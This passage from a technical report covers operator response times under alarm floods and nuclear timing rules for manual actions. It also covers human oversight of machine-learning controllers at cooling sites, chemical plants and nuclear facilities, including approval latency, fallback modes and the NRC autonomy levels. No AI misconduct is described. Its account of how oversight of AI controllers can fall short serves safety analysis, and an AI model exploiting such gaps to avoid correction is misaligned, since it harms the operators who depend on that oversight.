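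The number of drills matters too. An operator who fails one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59% of the time, and four of the 12 responses had only five drills each. It takes 29 consecutive successful drills to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in ten. None of the 12 responses had that many, but the 98 drills together are more than enough if the responses are similar enough to combine, as the three sites believe. A factor of ten is therefore plausible for a response that operators have practised, provided that they notice the alarm and have time to act. A factor of 100 is much harder to justify because it would take about 300 drills without a failure, or 15 years of drills at a plant where 20 operators each practise the response once a year.

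## Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms for the operators

The calculations in the previous section assume that the operator has only one alarm to handle. At the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion on 24 July 1994, according to the Health and Safety Executive's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000).

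The trouble began that morning with an electrical storm, according to HSE's investigation summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the rest of the plant. During the morning, staff shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

In the cracker, a valve on the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it was full, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A drum before the flare was supposed to catch any liquid. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains that automatic pumps had once emptied this drum quickly into storage tanks.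 Years before the accident, the refinery had replaced that arrangement with a much slower one that wasted less product. The drum overflowed into a corroded pipe designed only for gas, and the pipe broke.

About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Nobody died, because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

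HSE lists several failures besides the excessive number of alarms, including poor maintenance, the unassessed change to the drum and the attempt to keep the cracker running. The control room screens also lacked an overview of the process. An operator who compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have realised that the valve was shut. Fewer alarms would have given operators more time to make that comparison, but the valve reading would still have been false.

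### The time for each alarm

The explosion came about five hours after the storm first upset the plant. That was ample time to decide to shut down the cracker, and HSE concluded that the refinery should have done so. The operators had less time to find the shut valve, but they could have stopped the unit without finding it.

In the last 11 minutes, 275 alarms arrived, one every 2.4 seconds on average. If the two operators had divided them equally, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm. Together they could have completed four responses at the Los Alamos minimum of five minutes each. Most of the alarms probably didn't need a separate response, because a single fault can set off many, but the operators had to look at them to find out which ones mattered.

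Even a few simultaneous problems can be too many. The compressor alarm in the previous section left 20 minutes before the gas reached the danger limit, and a simple response took 8. An operator with nothing else to do would finish with 12 minutes to spare. If one other eight-minute problem came first, the operator would finish after 16 minutes, and if two came first, after 24, which is too late. The comparison between response time and time available therefore needs another term:

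waiting for earlier problems + response time + margin ≤ time available.

The same is true of any queue of decisions, including an AI agent's requests for approval. Giving the compressor a higher priority would make one of the other problems wait instead.

This is also a weakness in safety calculations that count on the operator. Layer of protection analysis examines one accident sequence at a time. An analyst may assume that the operator reduces the risk tenfold in each of five sequences, which is reasonable if they happen on different days. But if one storm starts all five, the same person has to respond to all of them, and the analysis overstates the protection.

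### Targets for alarm rates

After the accident, HSE published a review of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries, and EEMUA based much of its 1999 guide on that work. The guide contained the first widely used targets for alarm systems, and they have changed little since. The table shows the version in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre.

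| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of new alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Large deviations |

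An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. It is usually defined as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The final alarm rate at Milford Haven was 250 in ten minutes.

The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on how long an operator needs to deal with one. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before taking on the next alarm. The flood threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes can't have the same basis, because ten alarms would then take 100 minutes. An operator can keep up with that many only if most of them are minor or have the same cause.

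The evidence behind the targets is thin. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) attributes them largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the standards, and calls for more research on human performance to validate them. VanCamp was a voting member of one of those committees and worked for Emerson, which sells control systems. He advises plants to treat the targets as a starting point, and to survey their own operators and study past alarm floods.

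He describes the priority split as "conventional wisdom", and it makes sense in normal operation. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator on a 12-hour shift receives 72 alarms, of which about four are high priority. But even if only 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, the operators would have had about 14 high-priority alarms in 11 minutes.

### How well plants meet the targets

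Many plants have missed the targets by a wide margin. Operators at an Esso plant had to deal with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, according to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. One alarm every ten minutes would be 144 a day. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. In *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, an undergraduate dissertation that used company alarm data, Guy (2016) found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit. With a limit of 5%, that would be 25–30% of all alarms.

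An average can also hide alarm floods. In an example from VanCamp, an operator received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour over a month, somewhat above the 12 that the standards treat as the most a person can manage long term. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time, which implies that floods took up about 9% of the month but contained more than half of the alarms.

The BP refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had good figures for much of 2022 and a fatal fire on 20 September. The US Chemical Safety Board, known as the CSB, published the alarm rates for the console involved:

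| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| July, restarting after a planned shutdown | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% |

On the day before the fire, the console met the target for time spent in alarm flood. The next morning, a leak forced an emergency shutdown of one unit, which disrupted others. The console received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. At 5:41 p.m., an operator trying to lower the level in one vessel opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, towards another part of the plant. The naphtha overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas.

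The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and its colour on the screen marked it as high priority. The operator didn't radio colleagues outside until 6:17, and by then the console had received 55 alarms since 6:10. Two employees later drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46, killing them both.

The fire started 36 minutes after the high-level alarm. Under some of the rules in the previous section, that would be enough time to respond to a single alarm, although the accident probably became unavoidable before the fire started. The CSB concluded that operators could have prevented the fire or made it less severe if they had recognised where the liquid was coming from and closed the valve. It also found that the flood of alarms had overwhelmed and distracted them. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's new owner now measures alarm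 floods daily and monthly, and reviews every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

### Removing, grouping and suppressing alarms

Engineers can reduce the number of alarms in several ways, each with its own risk. They usually begin with the most frequent ones. According to VanCamp, as few as ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of the alarms in many control systems. Often a measurement is hovering around its limit, and the alarm switches on and off repeatedly. A short delay before the alarm sounds can solve this, but it leaves the operator less time to respond. Engineers can also remove an alarm that requires no action, but they may judge it by normal operation and remove one that would have been useful in an unusual situation they didn't consider.

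Grouping replaces several alarms that have one cause with a single alarm. When a pump stops, for instance, the operator may receive separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, although the pump alarm would be enough. But if the group also covers a second fault, such as a blocked pipe, the operator may not notice that fault because the group's alarm is already on.

Suppression hides an alarm while the condition that triggered it persists. The control system can do this automatically, for example by hiding low-flow alarms on equipment that is out of service. An operator can also *shelve* a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Automatic suppression depends on accurate data about the state of the plant. At Milford Haven, the system had the wrong position for a crucial valve, so a rule based on that position could have hidden the wrong alarms. Shelving removes an alarm from the list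 without fixing the problem that caused it.

Operators who get too many useless alarms may suppress all of them. Both the day and night drillers had switched off the entire alarm system before the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out in 2018. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, explains that the system would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, which is probably why the drillers disabled it. Leaving it on might not have saved the well, because the US Chemical Safety Board found that it wouldn't have warned the driller effectively.

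Reducing the number of alarms doesn't always help operators either. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues review two studies from the 1980s. In one, an advanced display cut the number of alarms by 80%, but the people using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The display also colour-coded the alarms, so the reduction alone may not explain the difference. The other study found no improvement in performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest that seemingly redundant alarms can help operators follow how a disturbance develops.

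They also ran their own experiment, in which 45 people who were not plant operators sorted alarm messages on a screen. A new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were ones the participants had to identify. People did worse at one message a second than at the slower rates. Their performance did not differ significantly between the two slower rates, or with the share of messages they had to identify. With only five people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only whether people could recognise a message, which is a small part of responding to an alarm.

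If the result holds for operators, suppressing alarms helps mainly by slowing the rate at which they arrive, and does little good once they arrive slowly enough to read. Stanton and colleagues would rather engineers define and present alarms better than block alarms that have already gone off.

Machine-learning tools for alarm floods should be tested in the same way. Such a tool might compare a new flood with earlier ones and suggest a likely cause. A trial should use the measures that Stanton and colleagues propose for any method of reducing alarms, including how quickly and accurately operators diagnose the problem and whether their actions succeed. A shorter alarm list or a correct match on recorded data would not be enough to show that the tool helps. The trial should also include faults that are absent from the tool's data, because operators most need help with unfamiliar upsets, and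 past floods are the least reliable guide to them.

### Deciding in advance when to shut down

Another way to protect operators from a flood of alarms is to make the most important decision, whether to shut down, before the flood starts. At both refineries, staff kept trying to save a process they could have stopped hours earlier. Toledo's operators had the authority to shut down a unit they considered unsafe, but one of them told the CSB that he had seen the situation as a "normal upset".

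After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure that specifies when operators must shut down the crude oil unit or put it into a holding mode. One trigger is excessive pressure in the unit's main tower. According to the CSB, the procedure would have required the refinery to take one of those steps before noon, almost seven hours before the fire. An operator can follow a rule like this during a flood of alarms without first working out what each one means.

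Stopping one unit can still cause trouble in others. Toledo's emergency shutdown that morning left the crude oil unit with fewer places to send its naphtha and contributed to the later upsets. A shutdown rule therefore also has to cover connected units.

The CSB also warns companies against relying on people to stop a process during an emergency. It concluded that an interlock on the naphtha valve would have prevented the overflow automatically. The original design had included one, but a review team in 2016 may have deleted it because the team considered a pressure relief valve sufficient. Without the interlock, the refinery relied on alarms to prevent the overflow, and on 20 September the operators had to notice those alarms among thousands of others.

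## Nuclear plants: how long before operator action may be relied on

Before a nuclear reactor may run, its owner has to show by calculation, in a safety analysis, that the plant would survive a list of possible accidents, such as a break in a cooling pipe. An analyst who *credits* an operator action assumes that someone will carry it out correctly and in time. In several countries, regulators generally don't let the analyst credit any operator action in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to cover that period. Operators may still act during that time, but the plant has to stay safe if they do nothing.

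Operator action is not relied on immediately because people are least reliable just after something goes wrong. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that operators may then be under stress and face many alarms before they understand the situation. In a 1982 cost estimate, which appears in *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. These rates were not measured, but if they are roughly right, operators are ten times less likely to fail after the early period, and automatic controls are still ten times less likely to fail than operators are then.

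### The 30-minute practice

Under the British principles, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. These figures are examples, and each design has to justify them.

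Like the definitions of process safety time, these rules count from different moments. WENRA counts from the event that starts the accident, and ONR from the moment the control room shows that a safety system is needed. If a leak takes four minutes to trigger that signal, an analyst can rely on operator action 30 minutes after the leak begins under WENRA's rule and 34 minutes after it begins under ONR's.

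The 30 minutes are a minimum. The plant's owner also has to estimate how long operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and the analysis uses whichever time is longer:

earliest credited start = the larger of 30 minutes and the estimated diagnosis time.

Suppose that a cooling tank will run dry 25 minutes after the alarm. Operators need 12 minutes to find the cause and 5 to start a backup pump, so they would probably finish after 17 minutes. But the analysis can't count on operator action before minute 30, so the pump has to start automatically or the designers have to fit a larger tank. With a tank that lasts 40 minutes, the analysis can count on the operators, because they would finish at minute 35 even if they began starting the pump at minute 30. If the diagnosis took 38 minutes, they would finish at minute 43, too late even for the larger tank.

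If the control room has to send someone out into the plant, ONR expects the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the action itself.

Some newer reactors need no operator action for far longer. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after the accidents in its safety analysis, without operators or mains power. Water flows by gravity from tanks inside the containment building and on its roof, and natural circulation carries the heat away. People have to refill the roof tank by the end of the 72 hours.

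### How ANSI/ANS-58.8 adds up the time

The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, builds the time up from separate parts instead of using one number for every accident. An operator action can count if

time to first alarm + diagnosis + manipulations + plant's response ≤ time until a design limit is exceeded.

The diagnosis interval is the minimum time between the first alarm and the first operator action an analyst may rely on. An earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets a separate minimum for each class of event. In the draft that preceded the standard, the classes ran from fairly common, mild disturbances to rare, severe ones such as a major loss of cooling water, and the interval grew with severity. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*,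 explain that operators would probably need the additional time to overcome the shock of a severe event. The standard therefore requires the plant to cope without operator action for longer when the stakes are higher, whereas many AI governance frameworks would call for more human involvement.

The next part is the time for *manipulations*, such as opening a valve or starting a pump. The standard allows at least one minute for each, according to an industry white paper that NRC staff commented on (NRC 2008). The draft had allowed 45 seconds, including time to check a light or meter and confirm that the action had begun. If a credited action is needed within 30 minutes, operators must also be able to perform it from the control room.

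The definition of one manipulation can change the total considerably. The white paper proposed counting two valve openings and a pump start as one manipulation if all three controls are on the same screen, which would reduce three minutes to one. It also proposed that diagnosis should take no longer than a manipulation if distinctive alarms lead operators straight to the right procedure. An NRC reviewer found this unrealistic, because a computer failure during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms and delay the diagnosis.

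The current edition of the standard is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in 2024. The 1994 edition was for designers of light-water reactors, the most common type. The 2019 edition also covers how plants validate, track and document the time limits on manual actions.

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, tested the draft's intervals on a control room simulator. Twenty-four groups of operators from three power companies went through ten simulated emergencies. They generally responded within the time the draft allowed, but their response times were not systematically related to the event's severity. These results support the length of the intervals more than the decision to vary them by severity. The lack of a relation to severity is weak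 evidence against the shock theory, since nobody in a simulator is in danger. The operators also omitted more than 5% of the required actions that the researchers checked, although one omission does not necessarily make the whole response fail.

### Winning approval for a manual action

The 30-minute practice allows exceptions, and regulators have approved many faster actions at American plants. The white paper's examples include shutting down the main coolant pumps within 15 minutes when the reactor's water comes too close to boiling. NRC staff asked whether the 15 minutes ran from the start of the event or from the alarm.

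In the 1990s, a growing number of plant owners replaced automatic actions with manual ones, or changed the time operators had, without enough analysis. NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (Information Notice 97-78, 1997) warned them about this. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner discovered that an emergency water intake might not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake, so it decided that operators would shut off the water to less important equipment. To allow time for this, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action because the owner had changed the basis of the plant's safety case without the necessary approval.

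Operators could not replace the automatic systems that protect the reactor's safety limits, except perhaps temporarily until the owner repaired them. For other actions, NRC reviewers examined the exact steps, the instruments that would show the steps were needed, the route operators would take and the conditions they would meet, their training and procedures, and how long it would take to recover from a mistake. They also applied a rule from the 1984 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 that an action is unacceptable if one wrong manipulation could push the plant beyond its design requirements.

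The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) gives more detailed guidance. A plant owner first calculates the time available, based on the plant's behaviour, and the time required, based on the operators' tasks. The difference has to include a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error. If the two times are less than 30 minutes apart, the reviewers look more closely and expect the owner to check the estimate by at least two methods. The NRC accepts ANSI/ANS-58.8 as a way to break down the task, but warns that its intervals come from tests with analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones.

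Next, the owner tests the action on a simulator of the plant in real time. All the operating crews take part, and the action has to pass two tests:

- the crews' average time is no longer than the estimate;
- every crew's time, plus the margin, is shorter than the time available.

Unlike the card drills at chemical plants, a full simulator can also test whether a crew notices the problem. If the action fails the test, the owner must change the design or the operating strategy and should consider automation. Even if it passes, the owner must monitor whether operators keep the skill.

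### One action through the time budget

After a pipe break at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, emergency pumps first draw water from a large tank. When the tank runs low, operators have to switch the pumps to water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building. In 1996, Salem's owner rewrote the procedure for this switchover and assumed that operators would have only 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small pipe break. According to the NRC, the new procedure also interrupted the flow of water to the core in some cases, which would cause the core to heat up.

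In the worst case, a valve between the tank and the pumps failed to close automatically. In the table below, the 11.3 minutes come from Salem. The other figures are assumptions, with one minute allowed for each manipulation. The table has no long diagnosis interval because the crew already knows that a pipe has broken and is waiting for the low-level alarm.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
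| The crew notices the low-level alarm and turns to the procedure | 1 | 1 |
| The crew carries out six normal manipulations | 6 | 7 |
| The valve stays open, which requires two more | 2 | 9 |
| Margin to discover and correct one mistake | 2 | 11 |

The time to spare is 4.3 minutes after the first two rows but only 18 seconds after all four. Salem's analysis had left out what the last two rows represent. The simulator could not reproduce the stuck valve, the crew trials did not include the additional steps, and the owner had not considered credible operator errors. The NRC concluded that the owner had not adequately justified the change.

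The 2016 criteria would require a trial that included the stuck valve. Suppose five crews took 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9 and 10.5 minutes. Their average of 8.7 minutes is within the estimate of 9, and every crew finished within the 11.3 minutes available. But the slowest crew's time plus the two-minute margin is 12.5 minutes, so the action does not meet the criteria.

The 30-minute rule might not have caught this problem. If the low-level alarm sounded 40 minutes after the break, the first 30 minutes would already be over, and ONR does not start a new 30-minute period for later steps in the same accident. The owner would still have to show that 11.3 minutes was enough.

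### Three Mile Island: overriding a correct response

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the automatic system responded correctly and the operators overrode it. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw the water level rising on one gauge and concluded that the cooling system was too full. Within minutes, they stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. About half of the core eventually melted.

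A rule about when to rely on operators can't prevent this, because it doesn't stop them from acting. ONR therefore also expects designers to limit what operators can do during the first 30 minutes. Operators should be able to start a safety system early, or step in if it fails, but not turn it off while it is working and the signal that triggered it persists. This restriction would probably have kept the pumps running at Three Mile Island, since low pressure had triggered them and the pressure stayed low.

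The disadvantage is that the signal may be false. If emergency pumps start by mistake while a reactor is running normally, they can overfill the system and cause a valve to stick open, and the reactor then loses cooling water. The industry white paper lists this as a case where operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the pumps or make another relief valve available. A lock that prevents one accident could therefore contribute to this one, unless designers make false signals very unlikely or provide another way to relieve the pressure.

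### The case against a fixed time

The main objection to a fixed time is that it ignores the difficulty of the task. Thirty minutes is far more than an operator needs to press one obvious button, but may be too little to find a leak when instruments give conflicting readings. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It also accepts that a crane driver at a nuclear site can respond much faster, because the driver is already paying attention and the right action is always to stop the crane.

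Fixed diagnosis intervals have a similar weakness. Beare and colleagues point out that operators often act before diagnosing the problem. Operators memorise immediate responses to certain alarms, and may work out what is wrong from how the plant reacts to what they do.

Replacing operators with automation also costs money. In 1982, NRC staff estimated that new criteria for operator actions would cost $72 million across 143 plants, but their cost-benefit estimate could have been wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. The agency closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it decided that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

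A fixed minimum time for operator action is useful because designers have to choose the size of tanks and pumps long before there is a finished control room or a trained crew to time. It also protects against optimistic estimates by owners who would rather not pay for more equipment. At Salem, a case-by-case analysis was wrongly reassuring because it omitted the hardest case.

This reply is convincing for a new plant but weaker for an existing one, where the owner can test real crews and may find new equipment difficult to install. ONR similarly has a strong expectation that new designs will meet the 30-minute rule, but it judges early operator actions at existing plants case by case and requires the owner to show why automation is not reasonably practicable.

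## AI in industrial control rooms

The automatic systems described so far follow fixed rules. For example, an interlock stops a compressor at a set temperature, and engineers can test whether it does. Some plants now also use machine learning to adjust valves, pumps and temperatures. These systems learn from data or simulations which adjustments work well, so no engineer has written down what they will do in each situation.

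On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain issued voluntary guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the systems that run physical equipment such as dams and wastewater works. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate led the writing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and latency (delay).

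The agencies also warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch.

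It is unclear how much of this advice applies to routine adjustments. The advice is to limit active control, not forbid it, and the US National Security Agency's (2025) summary of the guidance recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions. "Critical" classifies decisions by their consequences, as AI governance frameworks usually do, whereas a concern about latency would classify them by how quickly they must be made.

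### Approval takes time too

The agencies raise latency because AI may be too slow for some equipment, especially if the data has to travel to a remote server and back. Waiting for a person makes the delay longer:

total delay = data transmission + AI's calculation + person's decision + delay of the action.

If a pump needs a correction within two seconds and the AI takes three to send one, requiring human approval only adds to the delay. If a supervisor spends 30 seconds checking the correction, it arrives after 33 seconds. Requiring approval makes more sense as a way to limit which decisions the AI handles. An owner who insists on it can only give the AI decisions that can wait for a person, and has to leave the two-second corrections to a conventional controller.

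Approval can also help with the other concern, escalation, if the person approving an instruction recognises that it is bad. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies also suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. But a threshold used this way is an alarm, so it helps only if the operator has time to respond.

### Cooling Google's data centres

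From 2016, an AI system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and wanted the same energy savings without it. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

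Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks one. If operators still had to approve each choice, they would receive 12 requests an hour, or 288 a day. Industry standards also set 12 an hour as the long-term limit for alarms. An approval may take less work than an alarm, but operators would have to deal with the alarms as well.

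Operators set limits on Google's AI in advance by listing safety constraints that its actions must satisfy. The local control system then checks each action against its own list of constraints. The AI also discards low-confidence actions. Google restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have, giving up some savings for safety.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's conventional rules. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system switches to a neutral state automatically. Gamble and Gao describe the handover as seamless but don't give its duration. Each new setting takes effect without operator approval, so operators are out of the loop for each decision. They are probably on the loop for its consequences, because a server room takes some time to overheat.

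Gamble and Gao report for DeepMind that cooling efficiency improved by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. They don't mention how often operators took over or whether they did so in time.

More is known about a later version, which DeepMind and Google tested with the building-systems company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones score best, in this case for using little energy. The system could adjust 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. It used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

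The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the results of those actions, such as a later water temperature. The software could guarantee that the actions met their constraints, but could only predict whether the results would. The building managers had never written down limits like these. They could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but found it hard to list every unacceptable one beforehand. Some constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action.

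When that happened, or when a result went too far outside its limit, control automatically reverted to the conventional rules. DeepMind and Trane could each switch the AI off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its choices, but only Trane could switch it back on. Making the AI easier to stop than to restart is sensible when the fallback is safe.

One of the AI's better settings shows how difficult it can be for an operator to judge what to approve. The water supply had an upper limit of 45°F (about 7°C), but the sensor inside a chiller read two degrees higher than the main supply sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor showed 45°F. An operator asked to approve 47°F might well have rejected it as a violation. But the setting was correct only if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was faulty, the water was too warm, and a check that relied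 on that sensor would not have found the problem.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they were field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that they used reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe the trial and data-centre algorithms as similar. Whether the software uses reinforcement learning matters little for oversight, since operators need the same limits and the same way to take over in either case.

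### Two valves at a chemical plant

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI controls two valves on a distillation column that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The valves determine how much waste heat the column uses. Operators used to adjust them by hand because conventional automation could not compensate for changes in the weather, which disturb the column.

The plant handed control to the AI in stages, according to Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese company that supplied the AI. The AI first learned on a simulator. Engineers checked its choices against past and live data, and asked experienced operators whether the choices were satisfactory. During this stage the operators entered the AI's valve positions themselves, so they were in the loop. In January 2022 the AI began to move the valves directly, and it ran for 35 days with people only monitoring it.

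The AI keeps the liquid in the column within 5% of a target level. The plant kept its existing interlocks, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated interview, the plant's staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. They don't mention how long this takes, or how long the column could run with a valve in the wrong position. Without those two figures, an outsider can't tell whether staff could take over in time.

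The staff mention that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Phoning adds to the response time, which may be harmless while a liquid level drifts slowly, but a faster process would leave no time for a call. The plant could avoid the delay by letting operators stop the AI without asking and specifying when they must stop it. The calls also show that the operators could not tell a clever adjustment from a mistake, though in this case the AI's unusual choices seem to have been good.

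The plant formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and that no problems occurred. Chai (2026) reports three years of full operation in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation for Yokogawa. These results come from the supplier and its customer, who both have an interest in reporting success. They are good evidence that the AI can run the column in normal conditions, including summer and winter, but they include no serious AI failure that operators had to correct.

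### Newer systems

Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger process. In October, it announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). These gases can include highly toxic hydrogen sulphide, so an error could do far more harm than one in an office building's cooling. The companies introduced the AI in three phases and connected it to the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

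Honeywell's Experion Cognition is meant for abnormal situations, when operators are busiest. The company demonstrated it in 2026 at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Honeywell (2026), the system predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. An operator who would have had four minutes after the alarm could then have 9 to 14, above the five-minute minimum in the Los Alamos guidance. But Honeywell gives only an average and doesn't report how often warnings were late, missing or false, so safety calculations should still be based on four minutes.

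Experion Cognition can also act on its own, for instance by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) explains that the system's emergency responses are prepared in advance rather than invented during the emergency. A small language model turns written procedures into automated instructions, and the plant's experts verify each one before operators can use it.

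This moves human approval to a time when nobody is in a hurry. It seems compatible with the agencies' advice on language models, as long as the experts check the instructions carefully. But they can't check whether the system will apply an instruction in the right situation. If the system replaced a surprising but accurate reading with a calculated value, it could hide the first sign of a real fault, and any alarm that used that value would fail too.

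### The US nuclear regulator's levels of AI autonomy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a scale for AI in nuclear plants. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported on the draft, which ranked systems by how people and machines interact. The final version, in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, has five levels. The NRC calls them "notional", meaning they are illustrations, not legal categories. The last column of the table lists the equivalent terms used in this report.

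| Level | What the AI does | Where people are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plant uses no AI | Does not apply |
| 1: Insight | It assists with work that does not affect the plant's safety, security or control | In the loop |
| 2: Collaboration | It makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out | In the loop |
| 3: Operation | It makes such decisions and acts on them under human supervision | On the loop, if the supervisor has time to intervene |
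| 4: Fully autonomous | It operates and adapts without human supervision | Out of the loop |

DeepMind's move from recommending cooling changes to controlling the cooling directly would be a step from level 2 to level 3 if the cooling affected a reactor's safety. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny, which is reasonable because people have less chance to catch the AI's mistakes.

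The scale covers only AI, so a conventional system that shuts down a reactor without waiting for human approval is still at level 0. The scale also doesn't account for response time. An AI that changes a setting every five minutes and one that acts within milliseconds could both be at level 3, but a supervisor could stop only the first. The operator-action rules for nuclear plants would be a better test of whether that supervision counts as a safeguard.

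The NRC published an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and discussed regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop a year later. The agency's detailed guidance still has gaps, and Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors among them.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

When the AI is switched off, Google's cooling returns to automatic rules. At Yokkaichi, control of the two valves returns to the operators, because conventional automation never controlled them successfully. The agencies accept either fallback, but manual control depends on a skill that the operators no longer use every day.

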